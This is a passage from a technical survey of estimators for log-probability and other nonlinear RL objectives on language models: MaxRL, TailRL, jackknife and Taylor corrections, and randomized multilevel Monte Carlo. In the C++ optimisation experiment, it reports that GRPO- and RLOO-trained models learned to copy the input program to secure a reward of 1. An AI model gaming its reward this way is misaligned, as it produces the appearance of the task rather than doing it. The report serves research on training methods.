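| PKPO for pass@16 | 74.5 | 77.9 | 30.7 | 75.9 |
| MaxRL | 84.4 | 94.3 | 33.2 | 83.4 |

On GSM8K, MaxRL leads GRPO by 4 points with a single attempt (pass@1) and by almost 35 points with 1,024 attempts. During training, GRPO and RLOO pushed the success rate on most problems to either 0% or 100%, while MaxRL kept a broad spread. MaxRL was slower, overtaking GRPO and RLOO on pass@1 only after about 30 epochs, whereas they peaked after about 10.

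The largest runs trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 math problems for 1,000 steps, with 16 rollouts per problem. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on four benchmarks. It improved pass@k over both GRPO and the base model in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many attempts as MaxRL to reach the same success rate, given a perfect checker to pick out the correct ones.

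The gains are smaller without a checker. When the 4-billion-parameter model answered by majority vote over thousands of attempts, MaxRL beat GRPO by 74.0 to 72.4 percent on the MATH-500 benchmark and by 28.7 to 27.2 percent on Minerva. On the 2025 AIME, a competition for secondary-school students, MaxRL scored 26.7 percent and GRPO 23.3, a difference of one problem out of 30.

With 4,096 attempts at each of these 30 problems, the MaxRL model solved 27 at least once, while the GRPO model and the base model solved 23 each. The MaxRL model solved three problems that neither of the others did, but only 15 of its 12,288 attempts at those three were correct, which is thin evidence of a new ability. The other two models did assign these solutions very low probability, which fits the view that MaxRL had taught the model something new.

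### Sampling until enough rollouts succeed

The limit to polynomials applies only when the number of samples is fixed. Davis and Recht point out that a trainer can optimize log p exactly by sampling until a chosen number B of rollouts are correct, then averaging the score functions of those correct rollouts. Every group then has a correct rollout, so the factor 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ disappears. The number of rollouts needed is unpredictable, with an average of B/p.

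The same idea gives an exact estimate of the value of log p. Sample until the first success, and suppose it comes on draw K. The estimate is

−(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(K − 1))

or zero if the first draw succeeds. The term 1/k appears whenever the first k draws all fail, which has probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the average is −Σ (1 − p)ᵏ/k. This is the series for log p again, now with all its terms.

van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma (2020), in *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling*, trace the method to statisticians of the 1940s and 1950s. They use it to fit models of behaviour that researchers can simulate but cannot solve with formulas. The variance of the estimate never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64, even as p approaches zero. On three problems from cognitive science it generally gave more accurate parameters than a fixed number of samples with the same average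 cost. The method also spends samples where they are needed: an event with probability 0.5 takes two draws on average, and one with probability 0.01 takes a hundred.

Waiting for successes widens the class of functions with exact estimators, but not to every function. *Estimating odds and log odds with guaranteed accuracy* (2024) cites a theorem that DeGroot proved in 1959: an exact estimator exists if and only if the function has a power series in 1 − p that is valid whenever |1 − p| < 1. This admits log p, 1/p and √p. It excludes |p − 0.5| because of the kink, and log(1 − p) because that is infinite at p = 1. Estimating log(1 − p) requires waiting for failures instead. (Randomized multilevel Monte Carlo, the subject of a later section, uses random sample sizes for more general functions.)

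Sampling until the first success is impractical for language models on hard prompts. A prompt with p = 0.001 takes a thousand rollouts on average, and sampling never ends on a prompt the model cannot solve. Training therefore needs a limit, and a limit of n draws brings back the truncated series. If sampling stops at the first success or after n failures, the expected update is (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) ∇log p, the same as in MaxRL. Stopping early saves rollouts on easy prompts, but the update is noisier because it uses only one correct rollout.

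### Rewards between right and wrong

MaxRL's theorem requires rewards of 0 or 1. For other non-negative rewards, MaxRL suggests optimizing log E[r] with the same advantage formula, which outperformed GRPO on mazes where shorter paths received higher rewards. The estimate is no longer exact, because a ratio of two averages is generally biased.

*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends MaxRL to rewards between 0 and 1 while keeping the exactness. For every threshold in that range, such as 0.5, the method, TailRL, counts a sample as a success if its reward exceeds the threshold. The objective is the logarithm of the success probability, averaged over all thresholds. When rewards are simply right or wrong, the success probability is the same at every threshold, and TailRL reduces to MaxRL.

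To estimate the gradient, the method divides one unit of credit at each reward threshold equally among the rollouts above it. Suppose three rollouts earn 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. All three share the credit for thresholds up to 0.2, the better two share it from 0.2 to 0.5, and the best one gets all of it from 0.5 to 0.9. Their weights are 0.07, 0.22 and 0.62, whereas expected reward would give them 0.07, 0.17 and 0.30. In expectation, the estimate is the gradient of the first n terms of a series like MaxRL's, with best-of-k in place of pass@k. Subtracting the group's mean weight again lowers the order to n − 1.

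The most informative experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B to make slow C++ programs faster. The reward was 0 for a program that failed its tests and the speed-up for one that passed, so copying the input reliably gave a reward of 1. Models trained with GRPO and RLOO learned to copy. More than 98 percent of their programs passed the tests, and their mean reward settled just below 1. TailRL's programs failed more often, but their mean reward reached 2.92. On test problems, the best of 1,024 attempts by the TailRL model ran on average 7.7 times as fast as the original program, compared with 0.98 times for GRPO.

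### The case for the logarithm

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any transform of p over p itself. For a single question, every increasing function of p is largest when p is largest. With many questions, a flexible enough model maximizes every such function by answering all of them correctly. They add that log p is not a true likelihood when a question has several correct answers, which removes one argument for using it. On their account, the transform mainly affects the path training takes, and the best choice will vary with the task.

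The experiments suggest that the path training takes matters a great deal. RLOO optimizes pass@1 directly, yet on GSM8K it reached 27.5 percent on that measure, against 33.2 percent for MaxRL. PKPO optimized pass@16 directly and reached 53.6 percent, against 60.3 percent for MaxRL. In the C++ experiment, TailRL achieved nearly three times the mean reward of the methods that optimize mean reward. The methods that optimized each measure directly did not find the best solution by that measure. The results therefore favour the logarithm as a way to score well on these measures, but do not show whether it is the better objective.

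Transforms that favour hard prompts did not all perform equally well. The MaxRL paper also tested √p, whose weight grows only as 1/√p as p falls. On GSM8K, √p finished about 20 points behind MaxRL at pass@2048, and on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, MaxRL matched or beat it.

Zheng questions whether the logarithm is the right objective. *RL2ML* defines a family of objectives with weight p^(−γ), which gives expected reward at γ = 0 and the logarithm at γ = 1, and derives exact estimators for the truncated version of each. In a group with one correct rollout out of 16, the average score function of the correct rollouts is multiplied by 0.06 at γ = 0, 0.28 at γ = 0.5, 1 at γ = 1 and 8.5 at γ = 2, relative to a group where all 16 are correct. Large values of γ therefore base the largest updates on the fewest correct rollouts, and Zheng's variance formula shows that this increases the noise.

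Zheng proposes choosing the γ for which a small step of fixed length most improves the metric of interest, after subtracting a penalty for noise. The best γ then depends on the metric and on how readily each prompt responds to training. The argument is theoretical, with no training runs, and it considers only one step. A small step of fixed length raises pass@1 most when it follows the gradient of pass@1, so for that metric the criterion always selects plain expected reward. The GSM8K results agree with this early in training, when GRPO and RLOO were ahead, but not after 30 passes through the data.

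Zheng's warning about step size applies to the MaxRL results. A method with larger weights takes larger steps at the same learning rate, which alone can make it look better. The maze and language-model comparisons used one learning rate for all methods, and MaxRL's gradients on Qwen3 were larger than GRPO's. The MaxRL researchers reported trying a range of learning rates only for ImageNet, where the same value generally worked well for every objective.

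The logarithm's benefit also depends on the model's initial success rate. Ramasubramanian and colleagues gave maze models different amounts of supervised training, so their initial chance of finding a shortest path ranged from 0.01 to 1 percent. TailRL learned even from the weakest starting points, where GRPO and RLOO failed to improve reliably. All three methods learned well from the strongest starting points, and the differences between them narrowed.

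## Jackknife, Taylor and polynomial corrections

No fixed number of rollouts gives an unbiased estimate of log p, but a trainer can greatly reduce the bias without drawing more rollouts. The oldest general method is the jackknife, which estimates the bias by leaving samples out. Other methods calculate the bias from a formula, simulate it, or choose the estimate for every possible count in advance.

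### Cancelling the leading term

Let Tₙ be the plug-in estimate of g(m) from n samples. For a smooth g, its average has an expansion in powers of 1/n:

E[Tₙ] = g(m) + a/n + b/n² + …

The constants a and b are unknown but do not depend on n. An estimate from n − 1 samples has a leading bias of a/(n − 1). Multiplying the first estimate by n and the second by n − 1 turns both leading terms into a, and subtraction removes it:

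n E[Tₙ] − (n − 1) E[Tₙ₋₁] = g(m) − b/(n(n − 1)) + …

The bias falls from order 1/n to order 1/n², and nobody needs to know a. The smaller estimate needs no new data either, since dropping any one of the n samples provides it. The jackknife uses all n ways of doing so:

J = n × (full estimate) − (n − 1) × (mean of the n leave-one-out estimates)

For g(m) = m², suppose X of the n outputs have the property. Dropping one of these X gives the estimate ((X − 1)/(n − 1))², and dropping one of the other n − X gives (X/(n − 1))². Putting these into the formula and simplifying leaves

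J = X(X − 1) / (n(n − 1))

which is the exact estimator of p². With X = 2 and n = 8, for example, the full estimate is 0.0625, the leave-one-out estimates average 0.0663, and J = 8 × 0.0625 − 7 × 0.0663 = 0.0357, or 2/56. The jackknife is exact in this case because the bias of the squared frequency is p(1 − p)/n, with no further terms.

### Higher orders and their variance

Adding a third sample size cancels b as well. Jiao, Han and Weissman (2017), in *Bias Correction with Jackknife, Bootstrap, and Taylor Series*, give the general rule. With r different sample sizes, the coefficient of the estimate from size nᵢ is the product of nᵢ/(nᵢ − nⱼ) over all the other sizes nⱼ, and the combination cancels the first r − 1 terms of the expansion. For sizes n, n − 1 and n − 2, the coefficients are

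n²/2, −(n − 1)², (n − 2)²/2

At n = 16 the coefficients are 128, −225 and 98, which add up to 1. The three noisy estimates they multiply largely agree because they share most of their samples, but the large coefficients magnify the remaining differences. With a fourth sample size, the coefficients are about 683, −1,688, 1,372 and −366.

Even the ordinary jackknife, with coefficients n and −(n − 1), can have very high variance. Jiao and colleagues prove that for every n ≥ 4 there is a continuous function for which the variance is at least n²/e. Such a function has to change sharply between neighbouring fractions such as 3/16 and 3/15, which few training objectives do. For functions with four bounded derivatives, the jackknife reduces the bias to order 1/n². Spacing the sample sizes further apart also keeps the coefficients small. For example, sizes n and n/2 give 2Tₙ − Tₙ/₂ at any n.

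The absolute value is a more relevant problem, because its bias at the kink shrinks as 1/√n and the expansion in 1/n does not hold. When p is exactly 0.5, the plug-in estimate of the gap |p − 0.5| has an upward bias of 0.098 with either 16 or 17 samples. The jackknife removes all of this bias with 16 samples but none of it with 17. It is therefore unreliable for penalties on calibration or fairness gaps when the gap is near zero, which is where training is meant to bring it.

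### Taylor and bootstrap corrections

The Taylor correction subtracts an estimate of the leading bias, g″(m)Var(X)/(2n), with the sample mean and sample variance in place of the unknown values. For a square it gives the same result as the jackknife, provided that the sample variance has the usual divisor n − 1. For log p it gives

log(X/n) + (1 − X/n) / (2X)

The Taylor correction needs one evaluation of g instead of the jackknife's n + 1, but it requires deriving g″ for each objective and can overshoot. *Correcting Stochastic Update Bias in Preconditioned Language Model Optimizers* (Nayak, White et al., 2026) estimates 1/v from noisy measurements of v. Its correction can make the estimate negative when the measurements vary a lot, so the method replaces negative values with zero.

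The bootstrap estimates the bias by simulation. It treats the observed frequency X/n as the true probability, draws many artificial batches from it, and averages the difference between their plug-in estimates and g(X/n). Subtracting this average from the original estimate gives the corrected one. In the example with p = 0.2 and n = 8, the plug-in estimate of p² averages 0.06, the bootstrap-corrected estimate averages 0.0425, and the jackknife estimate averages 0.04, which is the true value.

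Each further round can correct the bias that the previous one leaves. Jiao and colleagues show that a few rounds behave much like a jackknife of the same order whose sample sizes are well spaced. Many rounds can increase the error. For |p − 0.5| with 20 samples, the worst error over all p falls for about 2,000 rounds and then starts to rise. Its limit is about 47.6, although the function itself never exceeds 0.5.

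### Gradients of a jackknifed objective

Training needs the gradient of J. If each sample is a smooth function of the parameters and some fixed random noise, the trainer can differentiate J directly to get a pathwise gradient. *Doubly Reparameterized Gradient Estimators for Monte Carlo Objectives* (2018) notes that J is a linear combination of plug-in estimates, so its gradient is the same combination of their gradients, and any improved gradient estimator for the plug-in objective also works for J.

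Language models produce discrete tokens, which have no such path. A trainer can instead weight each rollout by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under a frozen copy that generated it. The ratio equals 1 at the moment of sampling, and its gradient is the score function sᵢ. Using these weights in the sample averages makes J differentiable. For p², the gradient is

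(2 / (n(n − 1))) Σ XᵢXⱼsᵢ, summed over all pairs i ≠ j

Here Xᵢ is 1 if output i has the property and 0 otherwise. This is again the leave-one-out gradient, and its average in the running example is 0.4∇p, which is correct. Using J as a reward for the whole set and multiplying it by the sum of the score functions gives the same average but is noisier, because each output then also receives credit for pairs it does not belong to.

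Neither version requires more rollouts. Removing one sample from an average takes a subtraction and a division, so the extra computation is n more evaluations of g. This is negligible next to generating text unless g is slow to compute, as when it inverts a large matrix.

### From variational inference to language models

Nowozin (2018), in *Debiasing Evidence Approximations*, introduced the jackknife to the training of models with hidden variables. Such a model assigns a data point x the probability p(x) = E[w], where each weight w is computed from a random sample of the hidden variables. The importance-weighted autoencoder, a standard method, maximizes the logarithm of the mean of n weights. Nowozin showed that this logarithm estimates log p(x) with a bias of order 1/n, and proposed jackknife corrections of any order.

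*Doubly Reparameterized Gradient Estimators* reports that the first-order correction gave better estimates of log p(x) with fewer samples, but had higher variance. For a logarithm, the correction adds about half the squared relative error of the mean weight. This error is estimated from the same weights, so the correction is very noisy when a few weights are much larger than the rest. The plug-in objective is never above log p(x) on average, but the jackknifed objective can be, so training might raise it by increasing the error.

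*U-Statistics for Importance-Weighted Variational Inference* (2023) points out that the bias depends on the number of samples m used inside each logarithm, which can be smaller than the total number of samples n. One experiment draws 24 samples and applies the jackknife to subsets of 8 and 7. The estimator has the same bias as a jackknife with 8 samples, and averaging over subsets of all 24 reduces its variance. Using every subset would require computing about a million logarithms.

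The jackknife can also be applied when the samples don't all come from the same distribution. In *Importance Weighted Hierarchical Variational Inference* (2019), one term in the average comes from a different distribution than the others, which makes the estimate too high instead of too low. The jackknife there always keeps that term and leaves out each of the others in turn. A count that includes the scored rollout has the same structure, because that rollout is always counted while each of the other n − 1 may or may not be.

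In language-model training, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, use the jackknife directly in a reinforcement learning objective. They want a model to keep its safety training when someone later fine-tunes it for another purpose. They therefore maximize the lowest expected reward among all models within a certain distance of the current one, which leads to

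−λ log E[exp(−r/λ)]

For large λ, this is approximately the mean reward minus the reward variance divided by 2λ. The method, FRPO, penalizes prompts where some responses score much worse than others.

In the large-λ approximation, the plug-in gradient, averaged over all possible groups of n rollouts, scales the gradient of the mean reward by (n − 1)/n and that of the variance penalty by (n − 1)(n − 2)/n². With 8 rollouts per prompt, these factors are 0.875 and 0.656, so the penalty is a quarter too weak relative to the reward. The jackknife raises the factors to 1 and 0.964.

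Sabbaghi and colleagues report only one comparison of training with and without the jackknife, and it fits this calculation. The reward curves were similar during safety training, but after further fine-tuning, the model trained without the jackknife became harmful faster, as measured by the StrongREJECT benchmark. A weaker penalty on variance could reduce robustness in this way but would barely change the reward curve. The baseline used to reduce variance mattered more than the jackknife. Without it, training collapsed and the model produced gibberish. FRPO's largest gain was in mathematics, where a model kept 64.5 percent accuracy after fine-tuning on code, compared with 42.3 percent for GRPO. That result is for the whole method, so it does not show how much the jackknife contributed.

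Nayak and colleagues correct a bias in the optimizer rather than the objective. AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, divides each part of the gradient by an estimate of its typical size. If that estimate is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, it averages 1, but its inverse averages 4/3 instead of 1. To correct this bias, Nayak and colleagues use separate data for the gradient and the divisor, along with a Taylor correction. They chose the Taylor correction over the jackknife because the jackknife would require many matrix inversions in Shampoo, another optimizer they test. The table gives the loss on held-out text for a model with about 500 million parameters, trained from scratch.

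| Optimizer | Standard | Corrected | Other differences in the corrected run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 4.836 | 4.687 | Higher learning rate for most parameters |
| Sophia | 6.665 | 6.595 | Separate groups of 512 examples for gradient and divisor, instead of one shared group |
| Shampoo | 5.792 | 5.681 | Higher learning rate, and separate groups as for Sophia |

These differences make it hard to say how much of the improvement comes from removing bias. In instruction tuning, the correction changed the loss by 0.001 or less.

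The same bias arises in other recent work. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) uses the jackknife at inference, which reduces the number of samples needed to bring the bias down to ε from order 1/ε to order 1/√ε. The training target in *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) contains the logarithm of a sample average. The method does not correct the resulting bias, which is of order 1/n, and relies on a large enough sample to keep it small.

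### Rare answers

All these corrections assume that each term of the expansion is much smaller than the one before. For the entropy term −p log p, Jiao and colleagues give the first two terms of the plug-in estimate's shortfall:

(1 − p)/(2n) + (1/p − p)/(12n²)

At p = 1/n, the second term is about 1/(12n), the same order as the first. As p shrinks further, the second term grows without limit and the expansion becomes useless. The worst error over all p therefore remains of order 1/n after a jackknife correction, a result Jiao and colleagues credit to Paninski. They prove the same for the first few rounds of the bootstrap.

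The jackknife still helps, but less than its theory predicts. With n = 16 and p = 1/16, it reduces the error from −0.034 to −0.003. At p = 1/64, where the answer appears in fewer than a quarter of groups, it reduces the error only from −0.024 to −0.011. With n = 64 and p = 1/256, which keeps the expected count the same, the jackknife's error is −0.0028, a quarter of its value at n = 16 rather than the predicted sixteenth.

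For a reward of log p, the Taylor correction needs at least one occurrence of the answer, and the jackknife needs at least two because leaving out the only occurrence gives log 0. At p = 0.05 and n = 16, 81 percent of independent groups contain fewer than two occurrences.

Mohri and colleagues prove in their Theorem 9 that no choice of reward for a zero count makes the worst error of the Taylor-corrected reward, over all answer probabilities p, shrink faster than 1/n. The error here is the error in an answer's average reward multiplied by p, a weighting that suits policy gradients because the answer appears in a share p of rollouts. For any fixed p, this weighted error shrinks as 1/n².

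The proof considers answers with probability p = λ/n, which appear λ times on average in a group of n (λ here is unrelated to FRPO's). As n grows, the count approaches a Poisson distribution with mean λ, whose relative noise does not shrink. No single zero-count reward can make the reward right on average for every λ, because it would have to lie below −log n by about 1.15 for λ = 2, 1.26 for λ = 1 and 2.6 for λ = 0.1.

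Laplace smoothing, which adds a constant α to every count, avoids log 0 but does not remove the bias. Mohri and colleagues show that smoothing the counts in the Taylor-corrected reward brings back a weighted error of order α/n. Smoothing works better without the Taylor term, because adding α = 1/2 raises the logarithm by about 1/(2np). This cancels the part of the Taylor bias that depends on p and leaves a constant that does not affect the expected policy gradient. Near p = 1/n, however, the weighted error is still of order 1/n. At p = 0.05 and n = 16, for example, log((X + ½)/n) averages −2.74, while the true value is −3.00.

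### Choosing the whole table at once

An estimator based on a count is just a list of n + 1 numbers, c₀ to cₙ, with cₖ as the reward when the answer occurs k times. Mohri and colleagues therefore drop the logarithm formula and choose all the numbers together. They look for the list that minimizes the largest value of

| p × (average reward at p) − p log p |

over all p from 0 to 1. Multiplying by p makes this possible, because log p goes to minus infinity as p approaches zero while p log p goes to zero.

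At any given p, the average reward is a sum of the cₖ weighted by known probabilities, so the error is linear in the unknown cₖ. Checking the error on a fine grid of values of p turns the problem into a linear program, a standard type of optimization with fast solvers. For groups of 16 to 64 and a grid of 100,000 points, Mohri and colleagues report a solution time of a fraction of a second. The list of cₖ depends only on n, so the trainer computes it once and then looks up each reward by its count.

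The smallest case, n = 1, can be solved by hand. The best rewards are c₀ = −1.71 and c₁ = 0.08. The weighted error is then 0.077 at p = 0.09, −0.077 at p = 0.63 and 0.077 at p = 1. Reducing the size of the error at any one of these points would increase it at another.

With the best list, the worst weighted error is of order 1/n², and no estimator can improve on that rate. For any list, the average reward times p is a polynomial in p of degree at most n + 1. Approximation theory shows that the error of such polynomials in approximating p log p cannot shrink faster than 1/n², because the second derivative of p log p is 1/p, which is infinite at zero. The guarantee covers only the weighted error, so for an answer with p = 1/n², the reward itself could still be wrong by a constant amount however large n is. Such answers have little effect on the total gradient, but a trainer who wants the model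 to explore may care about them most.

Jiao and colleagues note that using the best polynomial approximation to entropy makes the bias tiny but the variance very large. The best entropy estimators use such polynomials only for small p, which lowers the bias for each answer from order 1/n to order 1/(n log n).

Mohri and colleagues address the variance with a second program. The user limits the worst weighted error, and the program finds the list within that limit with the smallest worst-case average squared reward. Loosening the limit allows a less noisy list, and at the extreme every reward is zero. Solving the program takes seconds and is again done before training starts. They also show that splitting the group in two and using one half to reduce the noise of the other does not help, because the variance stays the same to leading order and an equal split makes the remaining bias about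 four times as large.

### A mismatch between the analysis and the algorithm

The analysis assumes that the count follows a binomial distribution with n independent draws. But in Mohri and colleagues' printed algorithm, the count for each rollout includes that rollout, so it is 1 plus a binomial count from the other n − 1, and the program's c₀ is never used. This is the self-counting problem again, and it brings back an error of order 1/n.

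A bias correction that assumes the wrong distribution can increase the error. When each rollout is included in its own count, the curvature bias of the logarithm offsets about half of the self-counting error. A correction designed for independent counts removes that offset and leaves the full self-counting error. With p = 0.05 and n = 16, the Taylor correction moves the average log frequency from −2.32 to −2.00, increasing the error from 0.68 to 0.99. The lookup table has the same leading error.

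A simple fix is to compute the table for n − 1 samples and look up the entry for the number of times the answer occurs among the other n − 1 rollouts. That count is binomial, so the guarantee of order 1/n² holds again for the average reward. Alternatively, the trainer can keep the scored rollout in the count and apply the jackknife by leaving out each of the others in turn. The count then never falls to zero, and the estimate averages −2.89 in the same example, an error of 0.10. This estimate cannot distinguish much rarer answers, because with 16 rollouts it never goes below −3.74.

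The printed algorithm also subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation, and both steps change the objective further. Mohri and colleagues report no training runs. They say the table makes training more stable and accurate without adding overhead, but support this only with theory for a count that their algorithm does not use.

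## Randomized multilevel Monte Carlo, step by step

With sample sizes n and n/2, the jackknife gives 2Tₙ − Tₙ/₂, which is the full-sample estimate Tₙ plus the change from the last doubling of the sample. This removes all the bias only if all further doublings together would add the same change again, as they do when the bias is exactly proportional to 1/n. Randomized multilevel Monte Carlo estimates the later changes instead of extrapolating them. It usually draws a few samples, occasionally draws very many, and weights the results so that no bias remains.

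### One improvement at random

The averages of the plug-in estimates T₁, T₂, T₄, … approach g(m), so

g(m) = E[T₁] + (E[T₂] − E[T₁]) + (E[T₄] − E[T₂]) + …

This is a telescoping sum: each term cancels part of the one before. Level k is the step from 2ᵏ to 2ᵏ⁺¹ samples. Let Δₖ be any quantity computed from 2ᵏ⁺¹ samples whose average equals that step. Nobody can compute infinitely many steps, but one randomly chosen step is enough:

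1. Draw a level N at random, where level k has probability qₖ.
2. Draw 2ᴺ⁺¹ samples and compute Δ_N.
3. Report Z = g(X₁) + Δ_N / q_N, where X₁ is the first sample.

We draw level k with probability qₖ and divide by qₖ, so the probability cancels in the expectation. Every step therefore contributes its full average, and E[Z] = g(m).

McLeish (2010), in *A general method for debiasing a Monte Carlo estimator*, showed that random truncation of this kind can turn almost any convergent sequence of estimates into an unbiased one, though it adds randomness and may increase the mean squared error. *Exact ABC using Importance Sampling* (2015) credits Rhee and Glynn with finding the method independently. Vihola (2015), in *Unbiased Estimators and Multilevel Monte Carlo*, traces similar ideas in special cases back to 1983. Blanchet and Glynn applied the method to functions of expectations and to optimization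 in 2015, and Blanchet and colleagues later gave general principles that also cover quantiles and nested expectations.

The word "multilevel" comes from ordinary multilevel Monte Carlo, an older method by Heinrich and Giles. It takes most of its samples at low levels and a few at high ones, but it stops at a fixed top level, so the bias at that level remains.

### Comparing a sample with its two halves

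The obvious choice for Δₖ is the estimate from all 2ᵏ⁺¹ samples minus the estimate from the first 2ᵏ. A better choice compares the whole sample with both of its halves:

Δₖ = g(X̄) − ½ (g(A) + g(B))

Here X̄ is the mean of all 2ᵏ⁺¹ samples, and A and B are the means of the two halves. This antithetic difference has the same average as the obvious difference, because each half contains 2ᵏ samples, but it is much less noisy. If g is a straight line, the antithetic difference is always zero, since X̄ is the midpoint of A and B, while the obvious difference still varies from sample to sample.

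For a smooth curve, only the curvature is left:

Δₖ ≈ −g″(m) (A − B)² / 8

The gap between the halves typically shrinks as 2^(−k/2), so Δₖ shrinks as 2⁻ᵏ and its square as 4⁻ᵏ.

For g(m) = m² the formula is exact, and Δₖ = −(A − B)²/4. The gap A − B has mean zero and variance 2Var(X)/2ᵏ, so

E[Δₖ] = −Var(X) / 2ᵏ⁺¹

Summed over all levels, these averages equal −Var(X) × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = −Var(X). The one-sample estimate X₁² has mean m² + Var(X), so adding this sum cancels its bias exactly.

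In the running example, where p = 0.2 and Var(X) = 0.16, the one-sample estimate averages 0.2. The first three steps are −0.08, −0.04 and −0.02, which bring the average to 0.12, 0.08 and then 0.06, the plug-in average for 8 samples from before. The remaining steps add up to −0.02 and bring the average to the true value of 0.04.

### How often to draw each level

The usual choice is qₖ = r(1 − r)ᵏ, where r is a number between 0 and 1 (not a reward). High levels must be drawn often enough that dividing by their probability does not inflate the variance, but rarely enough to keep the average computation low.

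For a smooth g, E[Δₖ²] is at most some constant c times 4⁻ᵏ. The second moment of the correction is then

E[(Δ_N / q_N)²] = Σ E[Δₖ²] / qₖ ≤ (c/r) Σ (1 / (4(1 − r)))ᵏ

which is finite when 1 − r is above 1/4. The average number of samples is

Σ 2ᵏ⁺¹ qₖ = 2r Σ (2(1 − r))ᵏ = 2r / (2r − 1)

which is finite when 1 − r is below 1/2. Any r between 1/2 and 3/4 meets both conditions.

No value of r works for the obvious difference. Its square shrinks only as 2⁻ᵏ, so finite variance requires 1 − r > 1/2, while finite expected computation requires 1 − r < 1/2. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Unbiased Multilevel Monte Carlo methods for intractable distributions*, give this as the reason for using the two halves.

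Blanchet and Glynn chose the r that minimizes the product of the variance bound and the average number of samples, which gives 1 − r = 2^(−3/2), or about 0.354. Each level then adds about 0.71 times as much as the level below it to both the variance bound and the average number of samples. That average is 2r/(2r − 1) = 3 + √2, or about 4.4.

Blanchet and colleagues prove that the estimator is unbiased, with finite variance and finite average computing time, if g grows at most linearly, its slope varies smoothly near m, and X has enough finite moments. Rewards between 0 and 1 always meet the last condition.

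The number of samples per draw averages 4.4 but varies widely. About 65 percent of draws take only 2 samples, while one in 64 takes at least 32, one in 512 takes at least 128, and one in 4,096 takes at least 512. The variance of the sample count is infinite, and no choice of level probabilities qₖ can make it finite while keeping the variance of the estimate finite. The sample count has finite variance only if Σ 4ᵏqₖ is finite, and the estimate has finite variance only if Σ 4⁻ᵏ/qₖ is finite. The k-th terms of the two sums always multiply to 1, so they cannot both approach zero, and the sums cannot both be finite.

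Chopin, Crucinio and Singh (2024), in *Towards a Turnkey Approach to Unbiased Monte Carlo Estimation of Smooth Functions*, measured this variation in a model that separates mixed images. The number of samples used by the multilevel estimator had a mean of 12 and a variance of 22,400. For their own estimators, described below, the mean was 10 and the variance was 90. They point out that uneven workloads are a particular problem in parallel computing, where the whole job waits for the slowest processor.

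The estimates are also erratic. Suppose the random level in the running example is N = 2, which has probability 0.081. The trainer draws 8 outputs and splits them into halves. Two of the four outputs in one half have the property, and none in the other half do. Then A = 0.5, B = 0 and Δ₂ = −0.0625. Dividing Δ₂ by 0.081 gives −0.77. The final estimate of p² is 0.23 if the first output has the property and −0.77 if it does not.

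These values average 0.04 over many draws, but their variance is 0.174. The exact estimator of p², with 4 samples every time, has a variance of 0.011, about a sixteenth as much. The multilevel method is therefore a poor choice for polynomials, which have exact estimators at a fixed sample size. It is useful for smooth functions that have no such estimator, such as 1/(1 + p).

The method also works for objectives that apply g separately to each prompt. The trainer draws a prompt and computes Z from rollouts for that prompt, and Wang and Wang prove that the result is unbiased for the average over prompts. Because it is unbiased, halving the typical error takes 4 times as many rollouts, while the plug-in estimator needs 8 times as many for a smooth g.

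### Gradients

The gradient g′(m)∇m depends on two expectations. One is m = E[X], and the other is ∇m = E[Xs], where s is the score function. Treating the gradient as one function of this pair, the trainer can use the same construction:

Δₖ = g′(X̄) V̄ − ½ (g′(A) V_A + g′(B) V_B)

Here V̄, V_A and V_B are the averages of Xᵢsᵢ over the whole sample and over each half.

For p² in the running example, the one-sample gradient averages 2∇p. The first three levels add −0.8∇p, −0.4∇p and −0.2∇p on average, which gives 0.6∇p, the biased plug-in gradient for 8 outputs. The remaining levels reduce this to the correct 0.4∇p.

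Collecting the terms for each rollout shows how to run this in ordinary policy-gradient software. If the random level is N, rollout i gets the weight

Xᵢ (g′(X̄) − g′(mean of i's half)) / (2ᴺ⁺¹ q_N)

on its score function, and the first rollout gets an extra g′(X₁)X₁. A rollout's weight thus depends on how much the slope of g differs between the whole sample and the rollout's own half. If g is a straight line, the slopes are equal and only the extra term remains, which is the ordinary policy gradient from one rollout.

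A trainer can also apply the multilevel estimator to the slope g′(m) alone, as Ganesh and Aggarwal (2026) do in *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, and multiply the result by an estimate of ∇m. If the two estimates come from separate samples, their errors are independent and the product is unbiased.

Estimating gradients requires a smoother g than estimating values does, because the smoothness required of g is now required of its slope g′. *Leveraging Nested MLMC for Sequential Neural Posterior Estimation with Intractable Likelihoods* (Yang, Xiong and He, 2024) works out the conditions for the gradient of log m, which is the ratio ∇m/m, when every sample is positive. Provided the gradients of the log samples are bounded, the squared difference shrinks as 4⁻ᵏ if the samples have a finite fourth moment. With only three finite moments, the paper's bound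 shrinks as 2^(−3k/2). That bound guarantees a finite variance only if r is below 0.646, and the usual choice of r is exactly at this limit, so the guarantee no longer covers it.

### Sums and stratified draws

McLeish's original estimator uses every level up to the random one:

g(X₁) + Σ Δₖ / P(N ≥ k), summed over k from 0 to N

Level k now appears whenever N is at least k, so the formula divides its term by the probability of that event. McLeish also lets the decision to continue depend on the samples so far. For example, a trainer could continue while the improvements are large, provided the formula uses the probability of reaching each level given those samples.

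The sum uses several levels where the single term uses one, but if each level has its own samples, the lower levels require extra computation. Vihola shows that in this case the sum is never more efficient than the single term when both use the stratified draws described next and the best level probabilities. An estimator is more efficient here if the product of its variance and its computing time is lower.

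Stratified draws reduce the variance of an average over many estimates. With 64 independent draws and r = 0.646, the number of draws at level 0 averages 41 and varies by about 4 either way. A trainer can instead divide the interval from 0 to 1 into 64 equal parts, take one random point from each, and convert the points to levels. Level 0 is then drawn 41 or 42 times in every batch, and exactly one draw reaches level 4 or higher. The estimate stays unbiased, and the average amount of computation does not change.

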